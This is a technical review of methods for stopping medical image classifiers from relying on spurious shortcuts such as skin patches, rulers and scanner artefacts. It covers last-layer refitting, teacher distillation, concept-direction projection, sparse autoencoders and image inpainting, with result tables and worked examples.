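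Kirichenko and colleagues distinguish discarding majority images from showing minority images more often, and say the latter does not produce a robust classifier. Other researchers have got competitive results from reweighting with careful tuning. Strong regularisation and early stopping both help because they make memorising harder, but they require choosing the regularisation strength and when to stop training.

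### A test on skin lesions

Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023), in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, tried Deep Feature Reweighting on skin images with a realistic number of corrected examples. The shortcut was a coloured patch stuck to the skin. It appeared in 46% of the benign training images and none of the malignant ones, so the researchers pasted patches onto some malignant images. Their balanced set had 60 images per group, 240 in all. The table gives accuracy in per cent on the test images.

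| Group | Before the refit | After the refit |
|---|---|---|
| Benign, no patch | 94.3 | 77.7 |
| Benign, patch | 100.0 | 95.8 |
| Malignant, no patch | 64.4 | 85.8 |
| Malignant, pasted patch | 65.0 | 98.6 |
| Average | 90.1 | 87.4 |

Le and colleagues report that worst-group accuracy rose from 64.4% to 85.8%, but both figures are for the group that was worst before the refit. After the refit, the group with the lowest accuracy is benign lesions without a patch, at 77.7%. By the usual definition, which takes the lowest group at each measurement, the gain is 13 points rather than 21.

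It isn't clear that the gain came from removing a shortcut either. Before the refit, malignant lesions scored the same with a patch as without one. If the network had been treating patches as a sign of a benign lesion, pasting one on should have lowered the score. But the training set contained more than seven benign images for every malignant one, while the balanced set contained equal numbers. Refitting on equal numbers makes a classifier more likely to answer "malignant", regardless of how it treats patches. The table is consistent with this, since both malignant groups improved and both benign groups got worse.

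The 98.6% for malignant lesions with a patch is also suspicious, since a patch should not make a cancer easier to recognise. In the balanced set, every patch on a malignant lesion was pasted and every patch on a benign one was real. A classifier that could tell pasted patches from real ones could have used the difference as a new shortcut, which would have raised its score on the test images. This is a guess, but anyone who fills an empty group by editing images should check for this problem.

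### Good features first, skewed data second

Deep Feature Reweighting learns the features from skewed data and the last layer from balanced data. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2020) had earlier done the reverse in *Deep Learning Applied to Chest X-Rays*, learning the features from data without the skew and then fitting the last layer on skewed data.

The researchers studied 1,296 patients admitted to one hospital with acute respiratory failure. The target was congestive heart failure, and the training and validation sets were skewed so that an attribute, such as being 63 or older, matched the diagnosis in every patient. The researchers first trained the network on two large public X-ray collections, MIMIC-CXR and CheXpert. They then trained it to diagnose pneumonia in the hospital's own patients, using data in which pneumonia had no link to the attribute. Finally, they froze all but the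 last layer and fitted that layer to the skewed heart failure data, which had between about 480 and 760 cases depending on the attribute. The test set had 111 patients and no link between heart failure and any attribute. The table gives the AUC for heart failure.

| Training | Age | Sex | Body mass index | Race | Pacemaker |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All layers, starting from everyday photographs | 0.66 | 0.59 | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.55 |
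| All layers, starting from public X-rays | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.61 | 0.78 | 0.81 |
| Last layer only, starting from public X-rays | 0.78 | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| Last layer only, after the pneumonia task as well | 0.84 | 0.73 | 0.78 | 0.82 | 0.86 |

The main result is the rise from 0.66 to 0.84 for age. With only 111 patients, the confidence intervals are wide (0.54 to 0.77 and 0.73 to 0.92), though a paired comparison on the same patients favoured the last row over the first for all five attributes. But those two rows differ in three ways. The middle two rows differ only in whether training changed all the layers or just the last, and the gain between them ranges from 0.01 for sex and pacemakers to 0.13 for body mass index. Much of the improvement came from starting with a network already trained on chest X-rays.

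Jabbour and colleagues also measured how well the heart failure score predicted the attribute, which is a more direct test of the shortcut. The AUC for predicting sex fell from 0.92 with full training to 0.84 with the complete method. The corrected classifier's score was still better at separating women from men than at separating patients with heart failure from those without (AUC 0.73). Fitting the last layer on skewed data favors weights that use whatever information about sex the embedding contains.

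A second experiment tested a diffuse shortcut by blurring each X-ray with one of two slightly different filters, chosen according to the diagnosis. For the pair of filters that a network could tell apart most easily, full training of a network pretrained on everyday photographs gave an AUC of 0.53 and the complete method gave 0.69, compared with 0.82 for training on data without the link between filter and diagnosis. For the pair that was hardest to tell apart, the complete method reached 0.82. When the pneumonia data were also strongly linked to the filter, the method lost most of its benefit for the two easier pairs.

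The method suits a developer who has no balanced data for the target disease but has data for a related diagnosis that is free of the shortcut. Such a diagnosis may be hard to find at a single hospital, because a portable scanner or a marker associated with one serious illness tends to be associated with others.

### Guidance from a teacher trained on clean images

A small curated set can also guide the training of the whole network without being its only training data. *Preventing Shortcut Learning in Medical Image Analysis through Intermediate Layer Knowledge Distillation* (Boland, Tsaftaris and Dahdouh, 2025) first trains one network, the teacher, on a small set without the shortcut. A second network, the student, then learns from the large skewed set through distillation, which penalizes it for departing from the teacher's predictions.

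The comparison takes place at many depths. Boland and colleagues attach a small linear classifier to each of several intermediate layers in both networks, so that each layer gives its own probability of disease. The student's loss is

L = L_CE + Σᵢ αᵢ D_KL(pᵢ ‖ qᵢ)

L_CE is the ordinary loss on the diagnosis labels, pᵢ and qᵢ are the student's and teacher's probabilities at layer i, and αᵢ is a weight. D_KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero when the two sets of probabilities are equal and grows as they become more different. When a marker makes the student confident at an early layer, the divergence raises the loss, because the marker never helped the teacher make a diagnosis.

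The student's images need no shortcut labels, and the teacher's set needs only one of the two minority groups. In the worked example, the teacher's set could consist of the 25 diseased patients without a marker and 25 of the healthy patients without one.

Boland and colleagues tested this on pneumothorax in CheXpert (2,914 training images) and malignant lesions in ISIC 2017 (1,120). They added the shortcuts themselves, using either faint noise over the whole image or a small square. In the main experiments, the teacher trained on 20% of the images (about 580 from CheXpert and 220 from ISIC). The student trained on the rest, where the shortcut matched the diagnosis in every image. The table gives the AUC on test images where the shortcut was equally common in both diagnoses.

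| Collection and shortcut | Ordinary training | Student with teacher | Training without the shortcut |
|---|---|---|---|
| CheXpert, noise | 0.489 | 0.689 | 0.709 |
| CheXpert, square in a fixed place | 0.533 | 0.747 | 0.755 |
| ISIC 2017, noise | 0.521 | 0.775 | 0.749 |
| ISIC 2017, square in a fixed place | 0.600 | 0.777 | 0.809 |

The student's AUC nearly matches that of a network trained without the shortcut, and in one case exceeds it. The results for sensitivity, the share of diseased patients the classifier detects, are less reassuring. Boland and colleagues compared sensitivity between images where the shortcut indicated the right answer and images where it indicated the wrong one. With noise as the shortcut on CheXpert, the gap was 1.00 after ordinary training, 0.38 for the student, and 0.13 for the network trained without the shortcut.

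A teacher trained on 5% of the ISIC training images (56) still reduced the bias substantially, though less than one trained on more. But the method used more curated data than those 56 images, because the 286 ISIC validation images used to decide when to stop training also had the shortcut balanced across diagnoses. In a test on artificial brain scans, where the shortcut was weaker, the student's sensitivity gap still narrowed significantly without a balanced validation set.

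If the shortcut is easy to detect, very few images in the clean set can contain it. When 5% of the teacher's diseased images contained noise or a fixed square, the student was noticeably worse, but a square that changed position did little harm even at 15%. Real shortcuts are also harder to exclude than added ones. CheXpert images without an added square can still contain chest drains, so the "clean" teacher may have learned a different shortcut and passed it on. The table compares the student with ordinary training but not with the teacher, which a developer with a clean set could use as the classifier instead.

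Boland and colleagues also ran Group DRO, with the shortcut matching the diagnosis in 95% of images. For the fixed square on CheXpert, Group DRO left a sensitivity gap of 0.98, no better than the 0.91 from ordinary training, while the student's gap was 0.09. They used recommended settings without tuning them for these images, so the result is weak evidence of how well Group DRO could do, but it does show that having group labels isn't enough to remove the shortcut.

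### Is the last layer enough?

Refitting the last layer can only reweight the features the network already computes. If none of them reflects the disease, no choice of weights will help, and Kirichenko and colleagues' experiments include cases where this happens. Their networks are normally pretrained on everyday photographs. When they trained on Waterbirds from scratch, with fewer than 5,000 images, refitting raised worst-group accuracy from 6.9% to only 53.9%, compared with 92.9% for the pretrained network. On the much larger CelebA, skipping pretraining lowered accuracy by only about three points.

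Refitting also failed in an experiment with pictures that had a handwritten 0 or 1 in the top half and a car or truck in the bottom half. The task was to recognise the vehicle, and the digit was the shortcut. When the digit matched the vehicle in every training picture, the refitted network did no better than the 61.4% scored by a network that had learned from digits alone. When the two did not match in 1% of the training pictures, the refitted network came close to the best possible accuracy.

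This complicates the advice to save the minority images for the refit. Holding them all back makes the shortcut a perfect predictor of the label in the first stage of training, and a difficult feature may then go unlearned. Doing so caused no harm on Waterbirds and CelebA, where the networks were pretrained. But a faint lung shadow beside a bright metal token is arguably more like the truck beside the digit than like the images in those two datasets.

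Hameed, Nanfack and Belilovsky (2024) argue in *Not Only the Last-Layer Features for Spurious Correlations* that a network sometimes learns key information in its earlier layers but discards it before the last one. They therefore refit the classifier on features selected from all layers, and report significant gains in worst-group accuracy on several standard benchmarks. The drawback with 100 corrected examples is that there are already too many features to choose from, and this method adds many more.

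A third problem, which Le and colleagues found in their skin classifier, is that the same number can respond to both the disease and the shortcut. After the refit, about 96% of the last layer's weights were zero. Some of the discarded numbers responded mainly to patches, and some of the remaining ones responded to the lesion whether or not there was a patch. Others responded to the lesion on bare skin but to the patch when there was one. The last layer has a single weight for each number, so it can't keep the response to the lesion and drop the response to the patch. Le and colleagues show examples rather than a count, and they warn that the heatmaps behind them may be inaccurate. The problem is still plausible, especially for diffuse shortcuts.

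Distillation gives some indirect evidence that correcting only the end of a network may not be enough to remove a diffuse shortcut such as noise. When Boland and colleagues applied the teacher's guidance only at the student's final output, the sensitivity gap for noise on CheXpert was 0.83, compared with 0.38 when they also applied it at the intermediate layers. They also found that noise made a network overconfident from its earliest layers, while squares did so mostly in the later ones. The evidence is indirect because training a student to match a teacher's output differs from refitting a last layer.

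A developer can sometimes tell before refitting whether it could work. If the shortcut is local, the developer can cover it in the minority images and run the uncorrected network again, as with the grey background. If accuracy recovers substantially, the network has learned the features of the disease and the last layer is the right thing to fix. A diffuse shortcut can't be covered, so a poor result after refitting on 100 images could mean either that the network lacks those features or that the set is too small to find them.

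## Can a shortcut be removed from the network's internal features?

Refitting the last layer cannot separate the disease from the shortcut when the same number in the embedding varies with both. Other methods remove the part of the embedding that encodes the shortcut. They can recover much of the accuracy lost to a shortcut, and they can work with shortcut labels from a single diagnosis. Their main weakness is that this part may also carry information about the disease.

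### Estimating the concept direction

Most of these methods first estimate a concept direction, v, from patients who share a diagnosis. In the worked example, these patients could be the diseased group, 475 with a marker and 25 without.

The traditional choice for v is the weights of a linear classifier that separates marked from unmarked images. The alternative is to compute how each number in the embedding varies together with the shortcut label:

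v ∝ Σᵢ (aᵢ − ā)(tᵢ − t̄)

Here aᵢ is the embedding of image i, tᵢ is 1 if the image has the marker and 0 otherwise, and ā and t̄ are averages over all the labelled images. The developer then scales v to length 1. *Navigating Neural Space* (Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues, 2022) shows that for a yes-or-no label, this covariance points in the same direction as the average marked embedding minus the average unmarked one.

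The two methods can give quite different directions. For example, in an embedding with only two numbers, a marker might add 1 to the first, while the exposure of the X-ray adds the same random amount to both. The best way to detect the marker is to subtract the second number from the first, which cancels out the exposure, so the linear classifier learns the weights (1, −1). But the marker changes only the first number, so its true direction is (1, 0). The difference between the averages gives roughly that direction, because exposure averages out over many images. A developer who removed (1, −1) would also alter the second number, which the marker doesn't affect.

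Pahde and colleagues prove a more general version. When noise is correlated across the numbers, training a logistic regression or a support vector machine (another common linear classifier) favours weights that cancel the noise over weights that follow the concept. The weights also depend on the units. If one number in the embedding becomes ten times larger, an unpenalised logistic regression gives it a tenth of the weight, although the marker now shifts it ten times as far. Rescaling the numbers first helps, but in their experiments the covariance direction remained more accurate. The classifier is still better for deciding whether an image contains the shortcut, which is what's needed when ranking images for an annotator.

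One can measure the accuracy of v by inserting an artefact into images and recording how the embedding changes. *From Hope to Safety* (Dreyer, Pahde and colleagues, 2024) compared v with the average change using cosine similarity, where 1 is a perfect match. In the VGG-16 network, covariance directions scored above 0.90 and classifier directions scored below 0.60.

Those artefacts were artificial, but in *Reactive Model Correction*, Bareeva, Dreyer and colleagues studied light reflections, which occur naturally in skin images. They compared v with the change in each image separately, which is a stricter test because individual images vary. A covariance direction from ordinary labelled images scored 0.47, and a classifier direction scored 0.33. Using copies of the same images with and without a pasted reflection raised the covariance score to 0.62.

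Averaging also needs enough images. Suppose a marker shifts only 100 of an embedding's 2,048 numbers, each by one standard deviation. If the numbers vary independently, a direction estimated from the 475 marked and 25 unmarked patients would have a cosine of only about 0.73 with the true direction. The error in any single number is small, but the errors add up across the 1,948 numbers that the marker doesn't affect.

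### Projecting the shortcut out

P-ClArC (Projective Class Artifact Compensation), which Anders and colleagues introduced in 2022, replaces each embedding a with

h(a) = (I − vvᵀ)a + vvᵀz

Here vᵀ is v written as a row, and vvᵀ is a square matrix that, multiplied by an embedding, keeps only the part along v. The identity matrix I leaves an embedding unchanged, so (I − vvᵀ)a is the embedding a without its part along v. The last term replaces that part with the part along v of z, the average embedding of images without the shortcut. Every image then has the same value along v, so the rest of the network can no longer use that value to tell images apart. The same formula works on the output of an earlier layer.

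An example with two numbers shows how this works and how it can fail. The first number measures disease, and the second measures the marker. The classifier adds them and calls a patient diseased if the score is above 1. For simplicity, z contributes zero. The table compares the correct marker direction, (0, 1), with a misestimated one, (0.6, 0.8).

| Patient | Embedding | Score before | Score with v = (0, 1) | Score with v = (0.6, 0.8) |
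|---|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy, no marker | (0.2, 0) | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.03 |
| Healthy, marker | (0.2, 3) | 3.2 | 0.2 | −0.33 |
| Diseased, no marker | (2, 0) | 2.0 | 2.0 | 0.32 |
| Diseased, marker | (2, 3) | 5.0 | 2.0 | −0.04 |

Removing the correct direction lowers the score of the healthy patient with a marker from 3.2 to 0.2, and the classifier now gets all four patients right. Removing the misestimated direction, v = (0.6, 0.8), causes an error for the diseased patient without a marker, whose embedding is (2, 0). The embedding's component along v is 2 × 0.6 + 0 × 0.8 = 1.2. Subtracting 1.2 × (0.6, 0.8) leaves (1.28, −0.96), which gives a score of 0.32, so the classifier misses the disease.

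It also misses the other diseased patient. But it classifies both healthy patients correctly, so a developer who checked only for false alarms caused by the marker would conclude that the correction had worked. Lowering the threshold cannot fix this, because the diseased patient with a marker now scores below the healthy patient without one.

A different z would only replace one kind of error with another. If z were the embedding of the unmarked diseased patient, every score in the last column would rise by 1.68 and the classifier would classify all four patients as diseased.

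The misestimated direction has a cosine of 0.8 with the correct one, which is higher than the classifier directions had in Dreyer and colleagues' test. But the example is harsher than most real cases because the whole error lies along the disease direction. In an embedding with thousands of numbers, much of the error would fall on numbers that have little effect on the diagnosis.

### Training the network to ignore the direction

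RR-ClArC (Right Reason ClArC), which Dreyer and colleagues proposed, leaves the embedding alone and retrains the layers after it. It adds a penalty to the ordinary diagnosis loss, L_CE:

L = L_CE + λ (∇ₐf(a) · v)²

The gradient ∇ₐf(a) gives the rate at which the diagnosis score f changes with each number in the embedding. Its product with v is therefore the effect on the score of a small step in the marker's direction, and λ sets how heavily training penalises that effect. The layers up to the embedding have to stay frozen, or the network could start to encode the marker in another direction. In a classifier with several outputs, the penalty can apply to only some of them. For example, a classifier that reports both collapsed lungs and badly placed drains could ignore drains for the first task and still use them for the second.

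In the two-number example, the score responds equally to disease and marker. With v = (0, 1), the penalty reaches zero only when the marker's weight does. With v = (0.6, 0.8), it reaches zero at weights such as 1 for disease and −0.75 for the marker. With those weights, the diseased patient without a marker would again score 2, but the one with a marker would score −0.25 and go undetected. The diagnosis loss discourages such weights, because most of the diseased training patients have a marker and missing them raises the loss. It also discourages removing the shortcut at all, so the outcome depends on λ. Dreyer and colleagues found that accuracy on images with the shortcut rose with λ up to a point and then fell.

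They tested both methods on skin lesion images from ISIC 2019 and on X-rays of children's hands, where the task is to estimate bone age. They added the shortcuts themselves, to one class only. They brightened the whole X-ray, and in the skin lesion images they hid a message in the last binary digit of the pixel values, a change that is almost invisible. Each table cell gives accuracy in per cent, first on clean test images and then on test images that all contain the shortcut.

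| Network and images | Uncorrected | P-ClArC | RR-ClArC |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16, hands | 78.8 / 49.8 | 78.9 / 77.4 | 78.8 / 77.7 |
| ResNet-18, hands | 75.1 / 46.3 | 75.0 / 70.7 | 71.1 / 74.2 |
| EfficientNet-B0, hands | 78.2 / 44.3 | 65.2 / 35.1 | 77.6 / 70.3 |
| VGG-16, skin | 76.2 / 34.9 | 75.1 / 49.0 | 74.3 / 57.0 |
| ResNet-18, skin | 81.8 / 56.8 | 60.8 / 59.9 | 78.5 / 71.2 |
| EfficientNet-B0, skin | 84.2 / 62.9 | 19.7 / 29.6 | 78.7 / 75.6 |

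RR-ClArC raised accuracy on images with the shortcut by 13 to 28 points and lowered it on clean images by up to 5.5 points. P-ClArC did almost as well on the hand images with two of the networks, but it cut EfficientNet-B0's accuracy on clean skin images to 19.7%. Both methods used covariance directions, so a badly estimated v can't be the whole explanation. More likely, RR-ClArC lets the later layers adapt, while P-ClArC feeds them embeddings unlike those they were trained on.

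Dreyer and colleagues also measured the share of images with the shortcut in which a small step along v raised the score. A share of 50% would mean no consistent effect. On skin images, RR-ClArC lowered the share from 100% to 54% for EfficientNet-B0 but only to 76% for ResNet-18. This test is weak because it measures sensitivity only along the estimated direction. A network could have a share near 50% and still rely on a marker that lies partly in another direction.

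Pahde and colleagues tested how much the choice of direction affects RR-ClArC. They put a timestamp on 1% of the melanoma images in ISIC 2019, trained ResNet-18 on the altered dataset, and then corrected it. On test images that all had a timestamp, accuracy rose from 54% to 73% with the covariance direction, which was more accurate, and to at most 60% with directions from four kinds of linear classifier. But accuracy on clean images fell from 84% to 76% with the covariance direction and stayed at 82% or above with the others. On the hand X-rays, logistic regression did better than covariance for the same network (74% against 67% on images with the shortcut), possibly because useful signals were correlated with the artefact's direction.

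The same study also tests a naturally occurring shortcut, the coloured patches stuck beside some moles, and the gains from correction mostly disappear. Pasting patches onto every test image lowered the accuracy of the uncorrected ResNet-18 only from 84% to 79%, and correction with the covariance direction left it at 79%. Correction lowered EfficientNet-B0's accuracy from 82% to 79% with patches and from 87% to 84% without them. These two networks relied little on the patches, so the result is weak evidence of how the method would perform against a strong natural shortcut.

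### Correcting only some images

P-ClArC alters every image, including those without the shortcut, which may be the majority. This is harmless only if images without the shortcut hardly vary along v. Bareeva and colleagues found that skin images without the shortcut varied a good deal along it. Pale skin and white skin patches scored high on the direction for reflections, and both may matter for the diagnosis.

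Reactive ClArC therefore applies the projection only when an image meets a condition. The condition can be that a separate detector finds the artefact in the image, that the classifier predicts a diagnosis linked to the artefact, or both. In ISIC 2019, for example, reflections are linked to benign keratosis, a harmless growth. Images that do not meet the condition go through the original network.

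Bareeva and colleagues corrected for reflections, coloured patches and skin markings. Each cell below gives two accuracies in per cent, first on ordinary images without any of the three and then on images with a reflection pasted on.

| Correction | ResNet-18 | VGG-16 | EfficientNet-B0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.3 / 50.1 | 79.5 / 20.1 | 85.3 / 57.9 |
| P-ClArC, every image | 61.0 / 45.1 | 63.8 / 56.8 | 51.5 / 51.7 |
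| Only if the diagnosis matches | 83.3 / 59.5 | 78.2 / 47.7 | 78.6 / 65.7 |
| Only if the detector finds an artefact | 83.0 / 46.2 | 79.2 / 27.6 | 83.5 / 59.8 |
| Only if both | 83.0 / 50.3 | 79.2 / 27.4 | 84.4 / 63.0 |

Correcting every image lowered scores on ordinary images by 16 to 34 points, and the conditions recovered most of that loss. EfficientNet-B0 probably lost all its ability to tell the diagnoses apart. Its F1 score, which averages performance over the diagnoses and so penalises a classifier that neglects the rare ones, fell from 82.0% to 8.5%. With eight diagnoses, a classifier that called every lesion a common mole would score about the same.

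Applying the projection conditionally also leaves more of the shortcut in place. Reflections misled VGG-16 more than any other network. The projection raised its accuracy on images with reflections from 20.1% to 56.8% when applied to all of them, but only to 27.6% when applied only when the detector was triggered. Bareeva and colleagues attribute such shortfalls to conditions that fail to trigger. ResNet-18 did worse with the detector than with no correction, an exception to their claim that the reactive version consistently improves on the uncorrected network. Even the unconditional projection didn't remove the shortcut completely. In heatmaps of VGG-16's decisions, the reflection's share of the score fell from 46% to 21%.

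They also tested real images that contained one of the artefacts. For EfficientNet-B0, accuracy on these fell from 83.9% to about 60% under every version of the correction. The other two networks gained at most five points under a reactive version. The reported percentages all match whole numbers out of 56, so there were probably about 56 such images, and a five-point gain would be three patients. The fall for EfficientNet-B0 is too large to attribute to chance. The correction may have damaged useful features, or it may have removed a shortcut that usually gave the right answer on these images.

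### Rewriting a rule from one edited image

Before RR-ClArC and Reactive ClArC, Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues (2021) proposed a way to change a trained network's internal rules with very few examples in *Editing a Classifier by Rewriting Its Prediction Rules*. They started from a single image and an edited copy, such as a vehicle on a road and the same vehicle on snow. They treated one layer of the network as a memory that links input patterns to output patterns, and changed its weights so that the layer gave the same output for the edited region as it had for the original. They wanted the new rule to apply to other vehicles on snow, and tested the method on everyday photographs.

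A chest X-ray with a marker pasted on would be the medical equivalent. A single pair is unreliable because the edit changes more than one thing. When Bareeva and colleagues pasted a green box onto pictures of birds, the box covered much of the beak in one picture, so the difference between that picture and its copy reflected a missing beak as well as a new box. They relied on large sets of pairs to average out such accidents. If a pasted marker covered a faint shadow on an X-ray, correcting the network with that pair could make it ignore the shadow too.

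### Silencing units in a sparse autoencoder

A concept direction assumes that the shortcut lies along one line in the embedding. In April 2026, Ahsan, Tawadros and colleagues, in *Weakly Supervised Shortcut Learning Mitigation Using Sparse Autoencoders*, described a method that first breaks the embedding into many smaller pieces. A sparse autoencoder is a small network with two layers. The first turns the embedding into a longer list of numbers, called units, and the second rebuilds the embedding from them. Training minimises

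(1/M) Σᵢ ‖xᵢ − x̂ᵢ‖² + λ (1/M) Σᵢ Σⱼ |hᵢⱼ|

where M is the number of images, xᵢ is an embedding, x̂ᵢ is the rebuilt version and hᵢⱼ is the value of unit j for image i. The first term rewards accurate rebuilding. The second makes it costly for a unit to be active, so each image uses only a few. Units that are rarely active tend to respond to one recognisable thing, such as a patch.

Training the autoencoder requires no shortcut labels. The developer then uses a small labelled set to calculate the correlation between each unit's value and the shortcut label, and sets the 1% of units with the highest correlations to zero. The autoencoder's second layer rebuilds the embedding without them, and the classifier's original last layer makes the diagnosis.

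Ahsan and colleagues tried this on skin images in which half of the benign lesions but only 0.5% of the malignant ones had a coloured patch. Worst-group accuracy, which they report for malignant lesions with a patch, rose from 33.5% to 74.8% with ResNet-50 and from 38.6% to 58.9% with AlexNet, an older network. Average accuracy over the four groups rose from 71.6% to 83.2% with ResNet-50. These results used 200 labelled images per group, though the ResNet-50 figure hardly changed with fewer. Labels from benign images alone gave worst-group accuracies of 74.6% and 57.1%, which is useful for a hospital that has no malignant images with patches.

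There were 100 test images per group, so the interval around 74.8% runs from about 66% to 82%, well above the starting point. The cause of the gain is less certain. Rebuilding an embedding loses some detail even if no unit is silenced, and this loss may have contributed to the gain. The comparison didn't test that possibility, because it included no network with rebuilt embeddings and every unit left on. On Waterbirds, however, accuracy rose steeply as the first units were set to zero, which suggests that silencing them mattered.

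On the same dataset, accuracy stayed level until more than 70% of the units were switched off. Ahsan and colleagues take this as a sign that shortcut and disease are cleanly separated, but it may also mean that most of the units contributed nothing to begin with. When Sun, van Midden and colleagues (2025) trained a sparse autoencoder on 7.7 million small squares of tissue from pathology slides, only 74 of its 2,048 units were ever active (*Prototype-Based Multiple Instance Learning for Gigapixel Whole Slide Image Classification*).

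Sun and colleagues used those 74 units differently. They showed a pathologist the ten squares that activated each unit most strongly, and together they identified five units that responded to artefacts. Before the correction, three of the ten units that contributed most to decisions about prostate cancer had no diagnostic meaning and responded to blur or to the edge of the tissue. The researchers set the unwanted units to zero and retrained the classifier. For prostate cancer, accuracy stayed at 91.6% and the AUC fell from 0.970 to 0.964. For breast cancer, accuracy rose from 90.7% to 92.6% and the AUC fell from 0.918 to 0.913. The method needs no shortcut labels, but it does need someone who can judge 74 sets of pictures. Removing the artefacts did little harm to overall performance, but the test slides came from the same sources as the training slides and were not divided into groups, so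 it is unclear whether the correction helped the patients whose slides the classifier had misjudged because of artefacts.

### How much of the disease goes with it?

The main objection to all of these methods is that the shortcut and the disease can overlap in the network's features. Theory supports this objection. As Bareeva and colleagues note, Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022) showed that removing a concept by projection can also remove features that the task needs. The losses on clean images are consistent with that result. Giving up a shortcut usually lowers performance by a few points even without such overlap, but that can't explain a fall to 19.7%.

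The objection looks decisive against plain projection, at least without some retraining afterwards. It is weaker against RR-ClArC, because the diagnosis loss keeps training the network to use whatever helps it recognise disease. RR-ClArC's accuracy drops of up to 5.5 points may be acceptable if the shortcut is dangerous enough, but the accuracy figures don't show which patients are affected. A five-point drop would be more serious if it were mostly missed melanomas than if it were spread over all diagnoses, and the two-number example shows that damage to the disease signal can appear entirely as missed disease.

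Sparse autoencoders can protect patients without the shortcut because they rebuild the embedding as a sum, in which each unit contributes its value times its own direction. Setting a unit to zero removes its contribution, which was already zero in any image where the unit was inactive. The diseased patient without a marker would therefore keep a score of about 2 even if the marker unit's direction were as badly tilted as (0.6, 0.8). This protection holds only if each unit represents one feature, and many do not. A pathologist judged that 75% of the active units in Sun and colleagues' breast cancer slides and 86% of those in the prostate slides captured a single feature.

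A diffuse shortcut can be removed without hurting performance, even though it shares pixels with the disease. VGG-16 did no worse on clean images after either method removed the diffuse brightness shortcut in the hand X-rays. The difficulty depends on how much the shortcut and the disease overlap in the embedding. A network may easily represent a uniform change in brightness separately from the shape of a bone. A scanner's sharpness could be much harder to separate, because it alters the same fine edges that reveal a fracture.

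Before correcting anything, a developer can check whether v overlaps with disease features by comparing diseased and healthy patients without the marker and measuring how far each embedding extends along v. In the two-number example, both patients sit at 0 along the correct direction. Along the misestimated one, the diseased patient sits at 1.2 and the healthy one at 0.12, a sign that the projection would remove disease information. The check should not reuse the patients used to estimate v, because v already reflects their individual quirks. In the worked example, this means splitting the 25 unmarked diseased patients between estimating v and checking it, which leaves enough to detect a large overlap but not a moderate one.

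## Can edited or marked-up images teach the classifier to ignore a shortcut?

Edited images can weaken a shortcut even when the training data contain no minority patients, because the edits supply the missing images. But edits usually change more than intended. The classifier may learn to detect the editing, and a program that repaints an image may paint over the disease. Masks leave the image as it is and mark which parts are irrelevant, but they only suit shortcuts confined to part of the image.

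### Painting patches in and out

Nauta, Walsh and colleagues (2021), in *Uncovering and Correcting Shortcut Learning in Machine Learning Models for Skin Cancer*, studied the coloured patches that appear beside some moles. Patches were in 8,973 of their 19,298 benign images and none of the 2,506 malignant ones. They trained VGG-16 on 80% of the images in the ordinary way, then edited the test images to see how patches affected its predictions.

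To remove a patch, Nauta and colleagues cut it out and filled the hole with an inpainting network, which predicts plausible pixels from the surroundings. The network had first learned to fill gaps in photographs of celebrities' faces, and they trained it further on skin images without patches so that it would fill the holes with plain skin. The hole had to be slightly larger than the patch, because a leftover coloured rim could lead the network to rebuild the patch. To insert a patch, they copied one from a benign image onto a malignant one. They discarded images in which the patch covered part of the lesion, which left 361 images.

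They then painted the patches out of all the training images and retrained the classifier. The table gives the percentage of test images each version classified correctly.

| Test images | Original classifier | Retrained classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Benign, with patch | 99.9 | 99.9 |
| The same images, patch painted out | 78.8 | 99.3 |
| Malignant, unedited | 88.6 | 83.9 |
| The same images, patch inserted | 19.1 | 51.2 |

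The original classifier detected 320 of 361 cancers without an inserted patch, but only 69 with one. As a control, Nauta and colleagues instead painted skin over the same spots, and the scores changed much less. The patch itself therefore caused the drop, rather than the loss of whatever it covered.

Retraining fixed the problem on benign images but only about half of it on malignant ones, where inserting a patch still reduced the number of detected cancers from 303 to 185. Nauta and colleagues suggest that patches had become unfamiliar to the classifier, which made its predictions unreliable. Painting out every patch removes the false link, but it doesn't teach the classifier that patches are irrelevant. If no training image has a patch, the loss doesn't depend on how the classifier would respond to one. The layers that compute the features also stayed frozen, so any feature that responded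 to patches remained. Showing patches equally often with both diagnoses would address the problem more directly.

Painting can also create a new shortcut. In the second training set, only benign images contained painted skin, so the classifier could have learned that painted skin means benign. Nauta and colleagues tested for this by painting over random areas of images that had never had a patch. The share of cancers detected fell from 90.2% to 87.0% for the original classifier and from 86.8% to 79.3% for the retrained one. The drop was more than twice as large after retraining, as one would expect if the classifier had learned to associate paint with benign lesions, though some of the drop came from paint that covered part of a lesion. Nauta and colleagues see little evidence of a new shortcut, but they propose painting random areas of other training images too, so that paint no longer indicates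 the diagnosis.

### Repainting everything except the lesion

More recent methods edit images with diffusion models, which are networks trained to remove random noise from images. A diffusion model can generate a new image by starting from pure noise and removing the noise in many small steps. To edit an existing image, a program adds noise to all or part of it and then steers the noise removal towards the desired result.

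*MaskMedPaint* (Jin, Gerych and Ghassemi, 2024) uses this to repaint the background of an image while a mask protects the lesion. The method starts with Stable Diffusion, a public model that generates pictures from text, and trains it further on the labelled medical images. It then gives the model the backgrounds of unlabelled "target" images from the setting where the classifier has to work. The model repaints everything outside the lesion in each training image to look like those backgrounds. The method adds the repainted copy to the training set with the original image's diagnosis.

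The method needs about 100 target images. With only 10 to 20, the model tended to memorise them and its backgrounds became less varied. The target images don't need labels, but Jin and colleagues used labels to choose them in the skin experiment. All 228 malignant training images had a ruler and none of the 811 benign ones did. The target set contained 50 malignant images without a ruler and 50 benign images with one. A developer following the same approach would have to find 100 of these minority images.

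The next table gives accuracies in per cent on 140 test images where rulers and melanoma went together, as in training, and on 140 where the link was reversed. The average of the two accuracies is also the average over the four groups.

| Training | Same link | Reversed link | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 93.0 | 14.6 | 53.8 |
| Everything but the lesion blanked out | 67.1 | 38.5 | 52.8 |
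| MaskMedPaint | 74.6 | 34.4 | 54.5 |
| Larger set of real images with both links | 62.8 | 74.2 | 68.5 |

Repainting more than doubled accuracy on the reversed images, where the ruler is linked to the wrong diagnosis, but the resulting 34.4% was still worse than guessing. Average accuracy hardly changed. The classifier relied less on rulers without getting much better at recognising melanoma. Blanking out the background did about as well as repainting, given the width of the confidence intervals.

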